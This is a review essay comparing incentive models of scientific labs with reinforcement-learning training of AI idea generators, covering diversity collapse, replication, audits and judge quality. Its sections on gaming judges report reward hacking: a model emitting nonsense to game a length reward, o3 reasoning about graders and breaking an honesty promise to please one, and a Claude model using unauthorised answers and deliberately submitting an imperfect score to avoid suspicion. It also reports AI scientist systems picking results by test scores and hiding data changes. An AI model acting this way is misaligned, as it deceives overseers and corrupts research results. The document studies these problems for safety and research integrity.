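When a risky success earns 10 points, risky labs average about 0.5 points per project, compared with 0.8 for conservative labs. Yet each type took over the field about equally often in the simulations. The best risky labs earn 1.8 points per project, and because only the winner of each contest founds a new lab, the many failures hardly matter. When a success earned nearly 16 points, enough to make the two averages equal, risky labs took over every time. Tougher competition also made risky labs more likely to take over.

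GRPO raises the average reward, so a bold style that averages 0.5 would lose to a safe one that averages 0.8. Some rewards discourage boldness further. In Tong and colleagues' tournament, an idea that beats all seven rivals 10 percent of the time and otherwise loses to all of them earns an average of 0.1, no matter how good it is when it wins. Kale and colleagues' scale gives the same 5 points to an idea with 40 predicted citations a year as to one with 4,000.

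Real careers may reward risk less than the simulation does. O'Connor's labs collect points throughout their lives, but a young scientist may finish only a handful of projects before a hiring decision. Even a lab with the top risky success rate of 18 percent would have a 37 percent chance of no success in five projects, compared with 0.03 percent for a conservative lab. O'Connor acknowledges the model leaves out this pressure.

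The model also assumes that students always share their supervisor's approach to risk, so chance alone would eventually eliminate either the risk-takers or the conservatives. Inherited success rates help risky research spread, but they also make it less risky over time, because the lineages with the highest success rates replace the others. Selection among labs can therefore favour risky research while reducing variety.

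There is less evidence about whether real science is narrowing. O'Connor cites claims that several fields are becoming more conservative and mentions grants that the US National Institutes of Health introduced to encourage risky research, but the simulation examines a possible cause of the trend and doesn't measure it. Lin, Risha and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that scientists who move readily between fields became a smaller share of new scientists. That decline took place over the twentieth century, whereas Si and colleagues' generator narrowed in 68 rounds of training.

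### Keeping ideas varied

Si and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. Adding earlier experiments to the prompt brought no significant improvement. Rewarding longer output stopped the generator's reasoning from getting shorter, but its total reward no longer rose. Penalising ideas that shared many words with those from the previous round kept the ideas from becoming more alike, but their scores were not markedly better than without the penalty. Si and colleagues ended these trials early, so longer ones might have turned out differently.

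Another option would be to give a failed idea the same score as the unchanged program. An idea that improved on that program would then earn more on average than one that only matched it, even if the better idea's code rarely ran. But training would also do less to discourage code that never works.

A penalty on shared words may also target the wrong kind of variety, since Zou and colleagues found that methods can converge while wording stays varied. Their remedy is to sort ideas into families of methods and adjust each score:

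adjusted score = score − λ × s × φ

Here s is the standard deviation of scores in the group, φ is how many standard deviations the family's usual score lies above or below the average family's, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If λ is 0.5 and a family lies one standard deviation above average, its ideas lose half of s. The best idea from each family keeps its original score, so the correction falls mainly on weaker variants of a popular method.

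In tests on a commercial recommender system, this correction didn't reduce success. The generator succeeded on its first try 69 percent of the time with the correction and 68 percent without it. With three tries, the figures were 83 and 79 percent. A person or a language model still has to define the families. And if a family scores higher because its ideas are better, the correction removes part of that advantage too.

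For search with fixed parameters, He and colleagues favoured less common kinds of edit, rejected edits too similar to recent ones, and occasionally checked progress on a separate test. Together, these measures reduced the loss of variety by 69.1 percent, and scores improved as fast as before or slightly more slowly.

Developers can also change the quantity that training raises. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that favours the best results over the average. In the form set out in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), the objective is

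J = (1/a) ln E[exp(aR)]

where R is the reward, E stands for the average over the generator's ideas, and a is a positive number. When a is close to zero, J is close to the average reward. As a grows, J approaches the highest reward.

Suppose a safe idea always earns 0.5, while a bold one earns 1 with a probability of 10 percent and otherwise nothing. The safe idea has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.1. But when *a* is 10, *J* is 0.5 for a generator that always proposes the safe idea and 0.77 for one that always proposes the bold idea. The bold idea has the higher *J* once *a* exceeds about 4.4.

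This helps only ideas that already succeed occasionally. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large value of *a* may reduce exploration of directions that score poorly now but could succeed later. Its method adds a reward for outputs whose effects on the generator's internal state are hard to predict, but an output can be hard to predict without containing a new idea.

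## Can a trained system game its judge in ways that labs cannot?

However widely a generator explores, training keeps the ideas that its judge scores highly, and every judge makes mistakes. Suppose a reward model overrates abstracts that report impressive results, even when nobody has run the study. A generator could come to exploit this flaw in three ways.

The simplest way for the generator to game its judge is through habit. Some of its abstracts already contain invented results, and because these score better, training makes them more common, even if the generator has no information about the judge.

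A trained generator could also work out what its judge rewards and write to suit it. The resulting abstracts can be identical to those produced by a habit learned in training, and the difference shows only when the generator's beliefs about the judge change. If it learns that a new judge penalises unsupported claims, a generator that writes to suit the judge changes its abstracts immediately, whereas a habit of making such claims continues until further training removes it.

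Finally, because a generator uses the same parameters for every task, an exploit learned on one task can carry over to tasks where it has never been rewarded.

In the lab model, labs act only from habit because they have no information about journals. Real researchers know a good deal about their judges, so they can also deliberately tailor their work to what those judges reward.

### What researchers admit

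Questionable research practices fall short of fraud but make research less reliable or misrepresent who did it. Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa (2026), in *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, asked 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities about 12 such practices. About 91 percent admitted to at least one, and the average was 4.3. The most common included listing authors who had contributed too little and citing work without consulting the original.

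The totals depend heavily on which behaviours a survey lists and what period it covers. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* describes an earlier survey in which 33 percent of respondents admitted at least one of ten questionable behaviours in the previous three years, while fewer than 2 percent admitted outright misconduct. The paper's own cross-national data show widespread involvement in questionable practices but not systematic use.

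The Portuguese researchers with over 20 publications in five years admitted to about one more questionable practice than those with five or fewer, with age, field and other factors held constant. This fits the lab model, in which careless labs publish more. But people who publish a lot also have more opportunities to list an undeserving author, and listing one doesn't make a finding false. The survey's response rate was 17 percent, and the number of publications explained only a small part of the differences in how many practices people admitted to.

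The perceived seriousness of a practice was a much better predictor of whether researchers admitted to it, and they tended to admit to those they considered minor. They didn't regard developing a hypothesis after seeing the results as serious, although it can make a chance pattern look like a successful prediction. This sounds more like habit than intent, since a student can learn the practice from a supervisor and repeat it in good faith. The survey questions often leave the motive open. *Researchers on research integrity*, a survey of European and American researchers, told respondents that such practices "might happen unintentionally".

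Grant applications provide better evidence that researchers deliberately try to influence their judges. In *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, 75 percent of respondents said they had at least sometimes overstated their confidence in a proposal's predictions over the past decade, and 28 percent said they did so more often than not. Applicants can hardly overstate their own confidence without thinking of the reader. They are also the closest human equivalent of an idea generator, since reviewers judge their proposals before anyone has done the research.

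### Selecting results without intending to

A research system can favour misleading results even if nobody has trained it to please a judge. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults. In these systems, language models carry out a study from the first idea to the finished paper. Both systems had to sort sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented this task so that the models could not have seen it before.

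To test whether the systems would choose easy datasets, the researchers gave them a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, under random names, and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty. In 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took whichever four datasets came first on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels, but when it could see the best earlier score on each dataset, the easiest group rose from 18 to 47 percent of its choices.

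Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would train on test data by secretly reversing 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. A system that had never seen those labels should then score at most about 80 or 70 percent, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or created its own, then reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention that the data had been changed.

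The metric test was the most direct check for deliberate misrepresentation. Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the label errors so that one measure came out lower. A system trying to look good would report the higher one. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order of the instructions. In all 20 runs where the instructions mentioned a particular measure first, it reported only that measure, including the ten runs in which the errors had lowered it. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures, and sometimes neither. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse by either system.

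They did find a strong bias in how the systems chose which results to pursue and report. For each of 20 projects, they collected five candidate experiments and ranked them by performance on the training and validation data, which researchers may use to choose between methods. The test scores originally had the same ranking. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores, left everything else alone, and let the system choose again. Each figure is the share of 200 choices:

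| Candidate, by training and validation performance | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems evidently used the test scores to choose, so those scores can't serve as an independent check. Suppose five methods each give the right answer 70 percent of the time, and a system tests each on 100 examples and reports the best score. If their errors are independent, the reported accuracy will be about 75 percent on average. With 10,000 examples, the number in Luo and colleagues' test sets, the exaggeration would be only about half a percentage point. Many experiments in medicine or psychology have samples closer to 100.

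This is a small-scale example of the habit route, and it required no plan to deceive anyone. The part of the system that compares experiments had access to the test scores and favoured experiments with high ones, much as a researcher might run five analyses and write up the most impressive.

A reader would have trouble noticing the four faults from the paper alone. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them with only the paper, it was right 51 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. With the code and logs as well, it was right 74 percent of the time. Automated research could be easier to check in this respect than research from a real laboratory, because a program can record every experiment it runs.

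### Leaks from the future

Optimisation can favour errors in an experiment in the same way. Si and colleagues, for example, had to block leaks that appeared several times during early development. In each case, a proposed change let the small language model they were training use the words it was supposed to predict, which raised its score without improving its ability to predict.

They responded by making the final test reveal the text one token at a time. For the mathematics task, they kept the code that measures accuracy in a separate file that the automated system could not open or change.

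The leaks don't show that any model intended to cheat, because redesigning this part of a language model can easily cause a leak by accident. But a search that keeps high-scoring changes will keep a leak with an excellent score and build further ideas on it. A laboratory can make the same mistake if a software error produces an exciting result, since researchers tend to look harder for errors when a result disappoints them.

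### When a model learned to write nonsense

Qiu and colleagues compared how readily GRPO and evolution strategies lead to reward hacking, or raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the same length, such as "7" for 3 + 5, would have earned as much as the correct one.

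Qiu and colleagues trained the model on just two questions, that sum and a small logic puzzle about penguins. They then tested it on eight others, such as what the capital of France is, collecting 20 answers to each. They ran every setting four times, for 1,000 steps each time, and both methods produced 30 answers per question at each step.

With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in short strings of meaningless symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies had no such penalty and never produced it. The table gives averages for the best settings, on a reward scale where the best scores are close to 1:

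| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence from the starting model | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategies, smaller random changes | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategies, larger random changes | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

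The averages leave out the runs that ended in nonsense, so the first two rows make GRPO look better than it was. This may also be why the KL divergence appears lowest without a penalty. The four runs of each GRPO setting differed a lot, while those of evolution strategies had almost the same reward.

The two citation-trained idea generators used penalties of 0.01 and 0.001, no larger than one that sometimes led to nonsense here. These penalties provide little reassurance against reward hacking, but they don't show that either generator hacked its reward, because the safe value depends on the task and the reward.

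Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it has many chances to hit on a symbol that happens to score well. Under evolution strategies, each altered model gives only its most probable answer. They also argue that evolution strategies raise the average reward of a whole neighbourhood of slightly different models. A trick that works for one exact set of parameters but fails for its neighbours would lower that average. They acknowledge that they still lack direct evidence for their broader account of why the two methods behave so differently.

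The neighbourhood argument depends on how fragile the trick is. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.8 in nearly every altered model, while a trick scores 1 where it works and 0 where it fails. The honest solution wins if the trick works in 40 percent of the altered models, because the trick then averages 0.4, but it loses if the trick works in 95 percent and averages 0.95. A string of odd symbols may be fragile, but confident wording probably isn't, since small changes to a model's parameters are unlikely to remove it. Evolution strategies might therefore prevent nonsense but still favour exaggeration.

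The way the models choose their answers could explain the result even if the neighbourhood had no effect. If a nonsense answer has a probability of one in 1,000, GRPO would sample it about 60 times in 60,000 answers and could reinforce it each time. GRPO also tends to narrow a model's outputs, which Ba and colleagues describe as a known problem, so a nonsense answer sampled early can become the model's fixed response. A model that always gives its most probable answer would produce the nonsense only if a change to its parameters made that answer the most probable one.

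Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the experiment with evolution strategies but letting the altered models choose their tokens at random. If the nonsense then appeared, the neighbourhood would not be what prevents it. The distinction matters for idea generators because some of their faults are common from the start. Tong and colleagues' starting model was already inventing results, and always giving the most probable answer does not prevent a fault that the answer already contains.

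In the tests by Hoy and colleagues, evolution strategies moved the parameters much further than GRPO did, so they don't avoid hacking simply by leaving the model mostly unchanged. In the conciseness experiment, however, the outputs changed less than under GRPO at a similar reward. Many of the parameter changes must therefore have had little effect on the answers.

The experiment is also small. Even if none of the 12 evolution strategies runs produced nonsense, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Qiu and colleagues measured length and KL divergence, not whether the answers were right, so they would not have counted a model that gave short wrong answers as hacking.

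Real labs may have some of the protection that the neighbourhood argument describes. A trick that works only for its inventor won't help their students, so it should spread less than one that anybody can use. But stopping data collection as soon as a result looks significant is easy to teach, so it could still spread.

### Models that reason about their graders

None of the cases so far requires a system to represent its judge. Since 2025, AI companies have published evidence that some models do.

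In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI examined versions of its reasoning model o3 from the part of training that builds skills, before any safety training. As training went on, the models more often discussed how someone might score or monitor the task in the reasoning they write out before answering. In tests of harmful behaviour, the share of answers in which the model said it was probably in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this part of training included no tests of that kind. The same trend appeared in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain it.

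A model can reason about its grader without cheating it. OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking during this stretch of training, and the model sometimes guessed wrongly what a test rewarded. Such reasoning was also rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT responses. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model is thinking. In one test, the model's written reasoning mentioned grading or oversight 54.9 percent of the time before the final stages of training and 2.7 percent afterwards. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the grader or had only stopped writing about it.

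*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure what a model is aiming for without relying on what it writes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another; in the other copy's, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then follows its own grader, the difference must come from what the copies believe about the grader, because a fixed habit would appear equally in both.

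They first checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or the company's leaders. In a test with short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to o3, again without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the company's leaders wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time if they said the reverse. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The model's beliefs about the grader therefore affected its behavior much more as training went on. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's style preferences, although the trend varied from test to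 test.

This is strong evidence of aim, but only for a particular kind of model and task. Developers train reasoning models heavily on programming problems with automated tests, where guessing what the tests check is often useful. Højmark and colleagues say their results apply only to the kinds of task they examined, and they studied versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release.

Other developers see similar behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of which appears only in the model's internal activity, not in its text. Anthropic found that this awareness increased during training and was lower in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues also mention an earlier Claude model that obtained answers without permission and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect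 score might look suspicious. Hiding success in this way goes beyond repeating whatever scored well before.

Evidence also suggests that training a model to cheat on one task affects its behaviour on others. Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86 points. This training had apparently made the cheating model more responsive to graders in general, even on harmless questions of programming style. Højmark and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which models that had learned to hack their rewards behaved worse on unrelated prompts.

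OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 and found none of this wider misbehaviour. There had been little successful hacking in o3's training, so the model may have had few exploits to carry over.

People also carry habits from one setting to another. A scientist who learns to exaggerate in grant proposals may start exaggerating in papers. If training strengthens a generator's general tendency to work out what a judge rewards, that tendency may also help it game judges it wasn't trained with.

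No published study seems to have tested whether a citation-trained idea generator deliberately games its judge. The o3 results make this plausible, especially since language models are already trained on a great deal of text about what gets papers published and cited. But habit alone could explain everything observed in citation-trained generators so far, including their invented results.

### Fixed judges and judges that adapt

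A generator in training can receive far more judgements than a scientist can. In Tong and colleagues' training run, the judge compared 112,000 pairs of ideas. A scientist who submits 200 papers in a career and receives three reviews of each gets 600 judgements. A failed attempt by the generator also uses up only computing time, while a scientist who submits nonsense may lose an editor's goodwill.

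The judge stays the same throughout such a run. A phrase or type of claim that gives an idea an advantage at the start still gives it that advantage after 100,000 comparisons, unless rival ideas have adopted it too. The mismatch can grow as the generator improves. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models can rely on features that happened to go with good answers in their training data, and systems become harder to evaluate as they improve.

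Human judges can adapt. A reviewer who has been misled may read an author's next paper more sceptically, and reviewers talk to each other. Rivals have a motive to look for mistakes because they compete for the same jobs and grants and can build a reputation by correcting a well-known finding.

This adaptation can be very slow, as psychology's decades of small samples show. Many reviewers also don't look closely. In the survey on grant funding, 70 percent of respondents said they had at least sometimes put too little effort into reviewing an application. Replacing them with AI wouldn't automatically help. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that unsound papers can get past AI reviewers too.

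The journals in the lab model are more like a frozen reward model than like real journals, because they accept every positive result for a million steps without ever tightening their standards. A trained generator could face a judge that is just as fixed, but with an ability to learn what the judge rewards that is closer to a real researcher's.

### Can developers stay ahead?

The best reply to this worry is that developers control the judge. They can give a reward model two versions of an abstract, one with an invented result and one without, and see whether the score changes. Chopra needed about 500 economists to measure the penalty for null results, but the equivalent experiment on a reward model might take an afternoon, and developers could repeat it for any flaw they thought of.

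Developers can also correct the judge or the task once they find a flaw, as Si and colleagues did with the leaks. In a post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes renewed efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour, and says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Developers have to find a flaw before they can correct it, and a more capable model can find subtler flaws.

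Several judges are harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges overrates 10 percent of a generator's ideas. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will overrate only 0.1 percent of the ideas. That is still 32 in a run of 32,000, but training reinforces such rare errors slowly. If all three judges learned from the same citation data, they might overrate nearly the same ideas, and the second and third would add almost no protection.

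Developers of image generators have tried related methods. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes reward models that learn to recognise typical defects, penalties for images about which the reward model is uncertain, and training that keeps the generator close to real data. The developers of one method of the last kind tested it in industrial-scale experiments with 10,000 human evaluations. Developers of idea generators would have more difficulty checking whether such methods work, because people can't spot a false hypothesis at a glance the way they can usually spot a distorted picture.

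How much a new judge helps also depends on whether the generator makes confident claims out of habit or to score well with its current judge. If it is only a habit, a judge that penalises such claims will gradually train it away. If the generator is trying to score well, it may drop the claims as soon as it learns about the new judge, and then look for whatever that judge overrates. The improvement would come faster but might last only while the generator believed that the new judge was scoring it.

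Developers could find out which is the case by adapting Højmark and colleagues' test. They would train one copy of an idea generator on documents saying that the judge prefers bold claims while scientists prefer cautious ones, and another on documents saying the opposite. If both copies kept proposing the same kinds of ideas, the developers would have some reason to trust a new judge to correct the generator.

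## Would replication and other remedies for labs work on a trained system?

Replication fails as a remedy for careless research in the lab model, even though a failed replication takes as many points from the original lab as 100 publications add. To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath used a simplified version without evolution, in which half of the labs were careful (effort 75) and half careless (effort 15). With enough replication, careful labs could score higher on average. But the highest scores still went to careless labs that nobody had caught, and in the full model new labs descend from top scorers.

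Gradient training raises the average reward, so a generator might respond to replication in a way that the simulated labs don't.

### When careful work pays

Suppose auditors replicate a share q of published findings, and each failed replication costs the original lab P points. The auditors confirm 80 percent of true findings and 5 percent of false ones. If we ignore the small bonus for a successful replication, 47 percent of a careful lab's audited findings fail, compared with 72 percent of a careless lab's. The careful lab's figure is high because 36 percent of its findings are false and because the auditors miss one true effect in five. The average earnings per step are then

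- Careful lab: 0.078 × (1 − 0.47qP)
- Careless lab: 0.199 × (1 − 0.72qP)

Careful labs earn more once qP exceeds about 1.14. With a penalty of 100, auditors would have to check only 1.1 percent of findings. But when qP exceeds about 2.13, careful labs lose points too, and a lab does best by publishing nothing. The table shows earnings over 100 steps with a penalty of 100:

| Findings audited | Average careful lab | Average careless lab | Careless labs with no failed replication |
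|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 | 19.9 | 100% |
| 1% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 87% |
| 1.5% | 2.3 | −1.6 | 81% |
| 2% | 0.5 | −8.7 | 75% |
| 3% | −3.2 | −23.0 | 65% |

At an audit rate of 2 percent, the average careless lab does far worse than the average careful one. But if five labs of each kind enter a contest, at least one careless lab escapes detection 999 times out of 1,000. That lab has about 20 points, against about eight for a successful careful lab. A bigger penalty would make no difference, because a lab that loses 100 points already cannot win. Auditors would have to check about 14 percent of findings to catch every careless lab in half of these contests.

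The full simulation seems to add a second reason for the failure. Its labs choose what to replicate at random from up to a million published results, most of which come from labs that no longer exist. Even if half of all studies are replications, 100 labs can attempt at most about 50 per step. Once the literature reaches a million results, the chance that anyone checks a given finding before its lab closes is about one in 400 at most. At a penalty of 100, qP is then at most about 0.25, so careless labs should earn more even on average. Replicating mainly recent papers would be a stronger remedy than the one in the simulation.

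A developer who trains a generator can choose which ideas to test and when. With the plain policy gradient, only the product of audit rate and penalty would matter, and the threshold would be slightly lower, at about 1.05, because careless work would no longer gain from its speed. The upper limit would remain. A generator has to answer the prompt, so it can't respond to an excessive penalty by publishing nothing, but it could propose ideas that are too vague to fail or that everyone already accepts.

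### What GRPO does to a large penalty

GRPO doesn't follow the average reward exactly, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group. Suppose a group contains G ideas with equal rewards, and one of them then fails a replication and loses P points. Its distance from the group's mean is P(G − 1)/G, and the standard deviation is P√(G − 1)/G. The penalty cancels out, which leaves an advantage of

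−√(G − 1)

This is −1.7 in a group of four and −2.6 in a group of eight, whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which changes the result to −(G − 1)/√G, or −1.5 and −2.5 for the same group sizes, again regardless of the penalty.

A large penalty can also shrink the differences between the other ideas' advantages. In the earlier example of four ideas for detecting forged photographs, the advantages were 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If the last idea also loses 100 points, they become 0.61, 0.59, 0.53 and −1.73. Training now encourages the third idea, which has a low predicted citation count, almost as much as the best one.

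Rare audits with large penalties therefore stop working under GRPO. Suppose a generator proposes careful and careless studies equally often in groups of eight, and earns a point for each positive result. By a rough calculation, auditors would have to check more than 40 percent of positive results before GRPO favoured the careful style, compared with about 1 percent under the plain policy gradient. As in the contest between labs, the outcome depends on how often auditors catch bad results, not on how severely they punish them.

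The same division can give a tiny reward too much influence. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines AI agents that earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt at the task failed, the bonus could account for almost all of the difference in scores, so it dominated training.

Developers can remove the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, but this can cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) compares ways to train a small language model to use software tools, with separate rewards for accuracy and correct format. The model used the correct format 76 percent of the time after training with standard GRPO and never after training with GRPO without the division.

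A better option is to standardise each part of the reward separately before adding them together. In the same comparison, this raised correct formatting to 81 percent and improved accuracy. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) used separate standardisation to enforce limits on behaviour. Developers set a target, such as a violation in at most 1 percent of attempts, and the program increases the penalty's weight whenever violations exceed it. The method kept closer to its targets than the usual method did in a simple grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. For an idea generator, a target could limit how many proposals fail when someone tests them. Developers would then not need to guess the right penalty, but they would still need enough tests to measure the failure rate.

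### When the lucky tail returns

Even if training follows the average, developers often select the best result afterwards. They may ask a generator for 100 ideas and keep the one with the highest score, or train ten generators and release the one with the best record. The second case closely resembles the contest in the lab model. If only 2 percent of findings are audited, the generator with the best record may well be a careless one that got lucky.

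*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out this mismatch for language models in general, since training improves the average answer while picking the best of many depends on the upper tail. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes the resulting harm as reward hacking that can happen without changing any parameters, because selection itself tends to pick out the reward model's largest errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a winner's curse, after the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated the item's value.

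Training that deliberately favours the best results has a similar weakness. The exponential objective in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* weights each reward R by exp(aR), so an idea that loses five points already has a weight close to zero, and raising the penalty to 100 makes almost no difference. If *a* is 1 and each positive result earns one point, auditors would need to check about two-thirds of positive results before training favoured careful work, however large the penalty. If *a* is above about 3, training would favour careless work even if auditors checked every positive result, because about 7.3 careless findings per 100 studies would survive, compared with 6.6 careful ones.

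Developers who want bold ideas face a serious conflict, because the objective that preserves rare breakthroughs also preserves rare lucky errors. This conflict matters less when the test is reliable. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* considers tasks in which a program checks each solution exactly, so the highest score belongs to a real success. In a psychology experiment, the highest score may belong to a lucky error.

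Choosing at random among several high-scoring outputs reduces dependence on a single overrated one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that turn images and instructions into actions. The improvement was only modest, because no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task success.

### Negative results and better review

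Smaldino and colleagues used a later version of the lab model to test remedies that journals and funders could introduce while universities kept hiring by publication count. Each lab has one trait, its false-positive rate, which starts at 5 percent. Studies cost money, so labs need grants, but careful work takes no longer than careless work. Journals publish a share p of negative results, and reviewers block a share r of wrong results.

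False discoveries fell substantially only when journals published negative results nearly as readily as positive ones, or when reviewers caught nearly every error. The two reforms worked better together, but they generally improved the published literature much more than the labs' methods.

A short calculation explains why partial reforms disappoint. When a hypothesis is false, a lab that correctly reports a negative result gets a publication with probability p, while a lab that wrongly reports a positive one gets a publication with probability 1 − r. Honest work therefore has the advantage only if

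p + r > 1

Neither reform alone can make a correct negative result more likely to be published than a false positive; at best, the two become equally likely. If journals publish half of all negative results, false positives still have the advantage when reviewers block 40 percent of errors, but not when they block 60 percent. Smaldino and colleagues tried 11 values of each number, and in 66 of the 121 possible pairs, a false positive is at least as likely to be published as a correct negative result. This fits their finding that labs' false-positive rates stayed high in most cases.

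The same condition appears in research on training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a judge that makes random mistakes. They measured the judge's quality by J, the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If J is positive, bad answers gradually disappear, and the mistakes only slow this down. If J is negative, bad answers replace good ones. When they added artificial errors to the reward while training a language model to write Python code, the outcome changed from improvement to decline at about J = 0, as predicted.

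For studies of false hypotheses, the lab model's J is p + r − 1. In the original version, journals accept every positive result and no negative ones, so J is −1, the worst possible value. The lab model therefore doesn't show that imperfect review must lead to decline.

This is encouraging for a generator rewarded for experimental results, because its developers could give positive and negative results from a sound test the same reward. Even rewarding a negative result 90 percent as much as a positive one would shrink the advantage of careless work to a tenth of its original size. That may not be enough for the simulated labs, which evolved for up to ten million steps, but a training run of a few hundred steps may end before the remaining advantage matters.

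A reward that doesn't depend on the result must also depend on whether the question is worthwhile, or a generator could earn it with sound tests of trivial claims. Registered Reports address this because reviewers judge the question and the method in advance. Reward models trained on citations also score untested ideas, but positive results are over-represented in the literature they were trained on. Developers could train them on Registered Reports instead, although far fewer of these exist.

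The training counterpart of better peer review is a more accurate judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of judges that make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict, although they also lowered final accuracy in some experiments. Mistakes that a model could learn to trigger were much more harmful. In one experiment, the judge wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. But when a similar trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it. Occasional checks may therefore stop a trick from spreading if they catch it often enough to remove its advantage.

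Gupta and Joshi also describe a judge that rejected 68 percent of bad answers from weak generators but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. For the strong generators, J is positive only if the judge accepts more than 83 percent of good answers. Adding more AI judges may not help much, because in another study they cite, the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

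### Lotteries, thresholds and audits

A funding lottery removes the advantage that successful labs have in winning grants. Smaldino and colleagues found that a pure lottery slowed the decline but led to the same outcome as funding the labs with the most publications, because universities still selected for publications. The counterpart in training is a random reward. If every reward were random, training would change the generator only in random directions. If only some were random, the rest would still push it the same way, but more slowly.

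Funding worked much better when it took labs' methods into account. When as little as 20 percent of grants went to the most rigorous labs and a lottery distributed the rest, false discoveries fell considerably. A modified lottery that excluded only labs with false-positive rates above 30 percent cut the false discovery rate by 60 percent in many cases. Both schemes were less effective when grants were large, because one early success could support a careless lab for a long time.

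These rules are powerful because a lab without money can't run studies, however publishable its results would be. To reproduce this in training, a developer would have to withhold all reward from proposals that lack rigour. For instance, a proposal might earn its citation score only if it included a large enough sample and a test that could prove its hypothesis wrong. If rigour just added a few points, high predicted citations could make up for a poor method.

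A threshold gives nobody a reason to do better than the minimum. In the lab model, publication pressure would push labs up to the 30 percent limit. With no other reforms, about three-quarters of what they published would then be false, so the larger gains must depend partly on better review and publication of negative results. A generator would likewise tend to settle just above its threshold, or learn to write proposals that only appear to meet it. Smaldino and colleagues warn that rigour is hard to judge and that people can game automated assessments.

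Barnett and colleagues simulated audits of whole labs instead of single papers. Auditing labs that produced 1.35 percent of all papers prevented the collapse in methods in 71 percent of runs, and auditing 1.94 percent prevented it in 95 percent. They estimated that the larger programme would cost about $16 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. But they assumed that audited labs and their parent and child labs would take more care afterwards. Without that assumption, only 0.4 percent of runs avoided collapse, compared with 0.2 percent with no audits.

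Closing bad labs did not help. In one comparison, audits prevented collapse in 90 percent of runs when no lab had to close, compared with 71 percent when labs did. A lab that suddenly put much more effort into being careful could lose out to its rivals because it published less.

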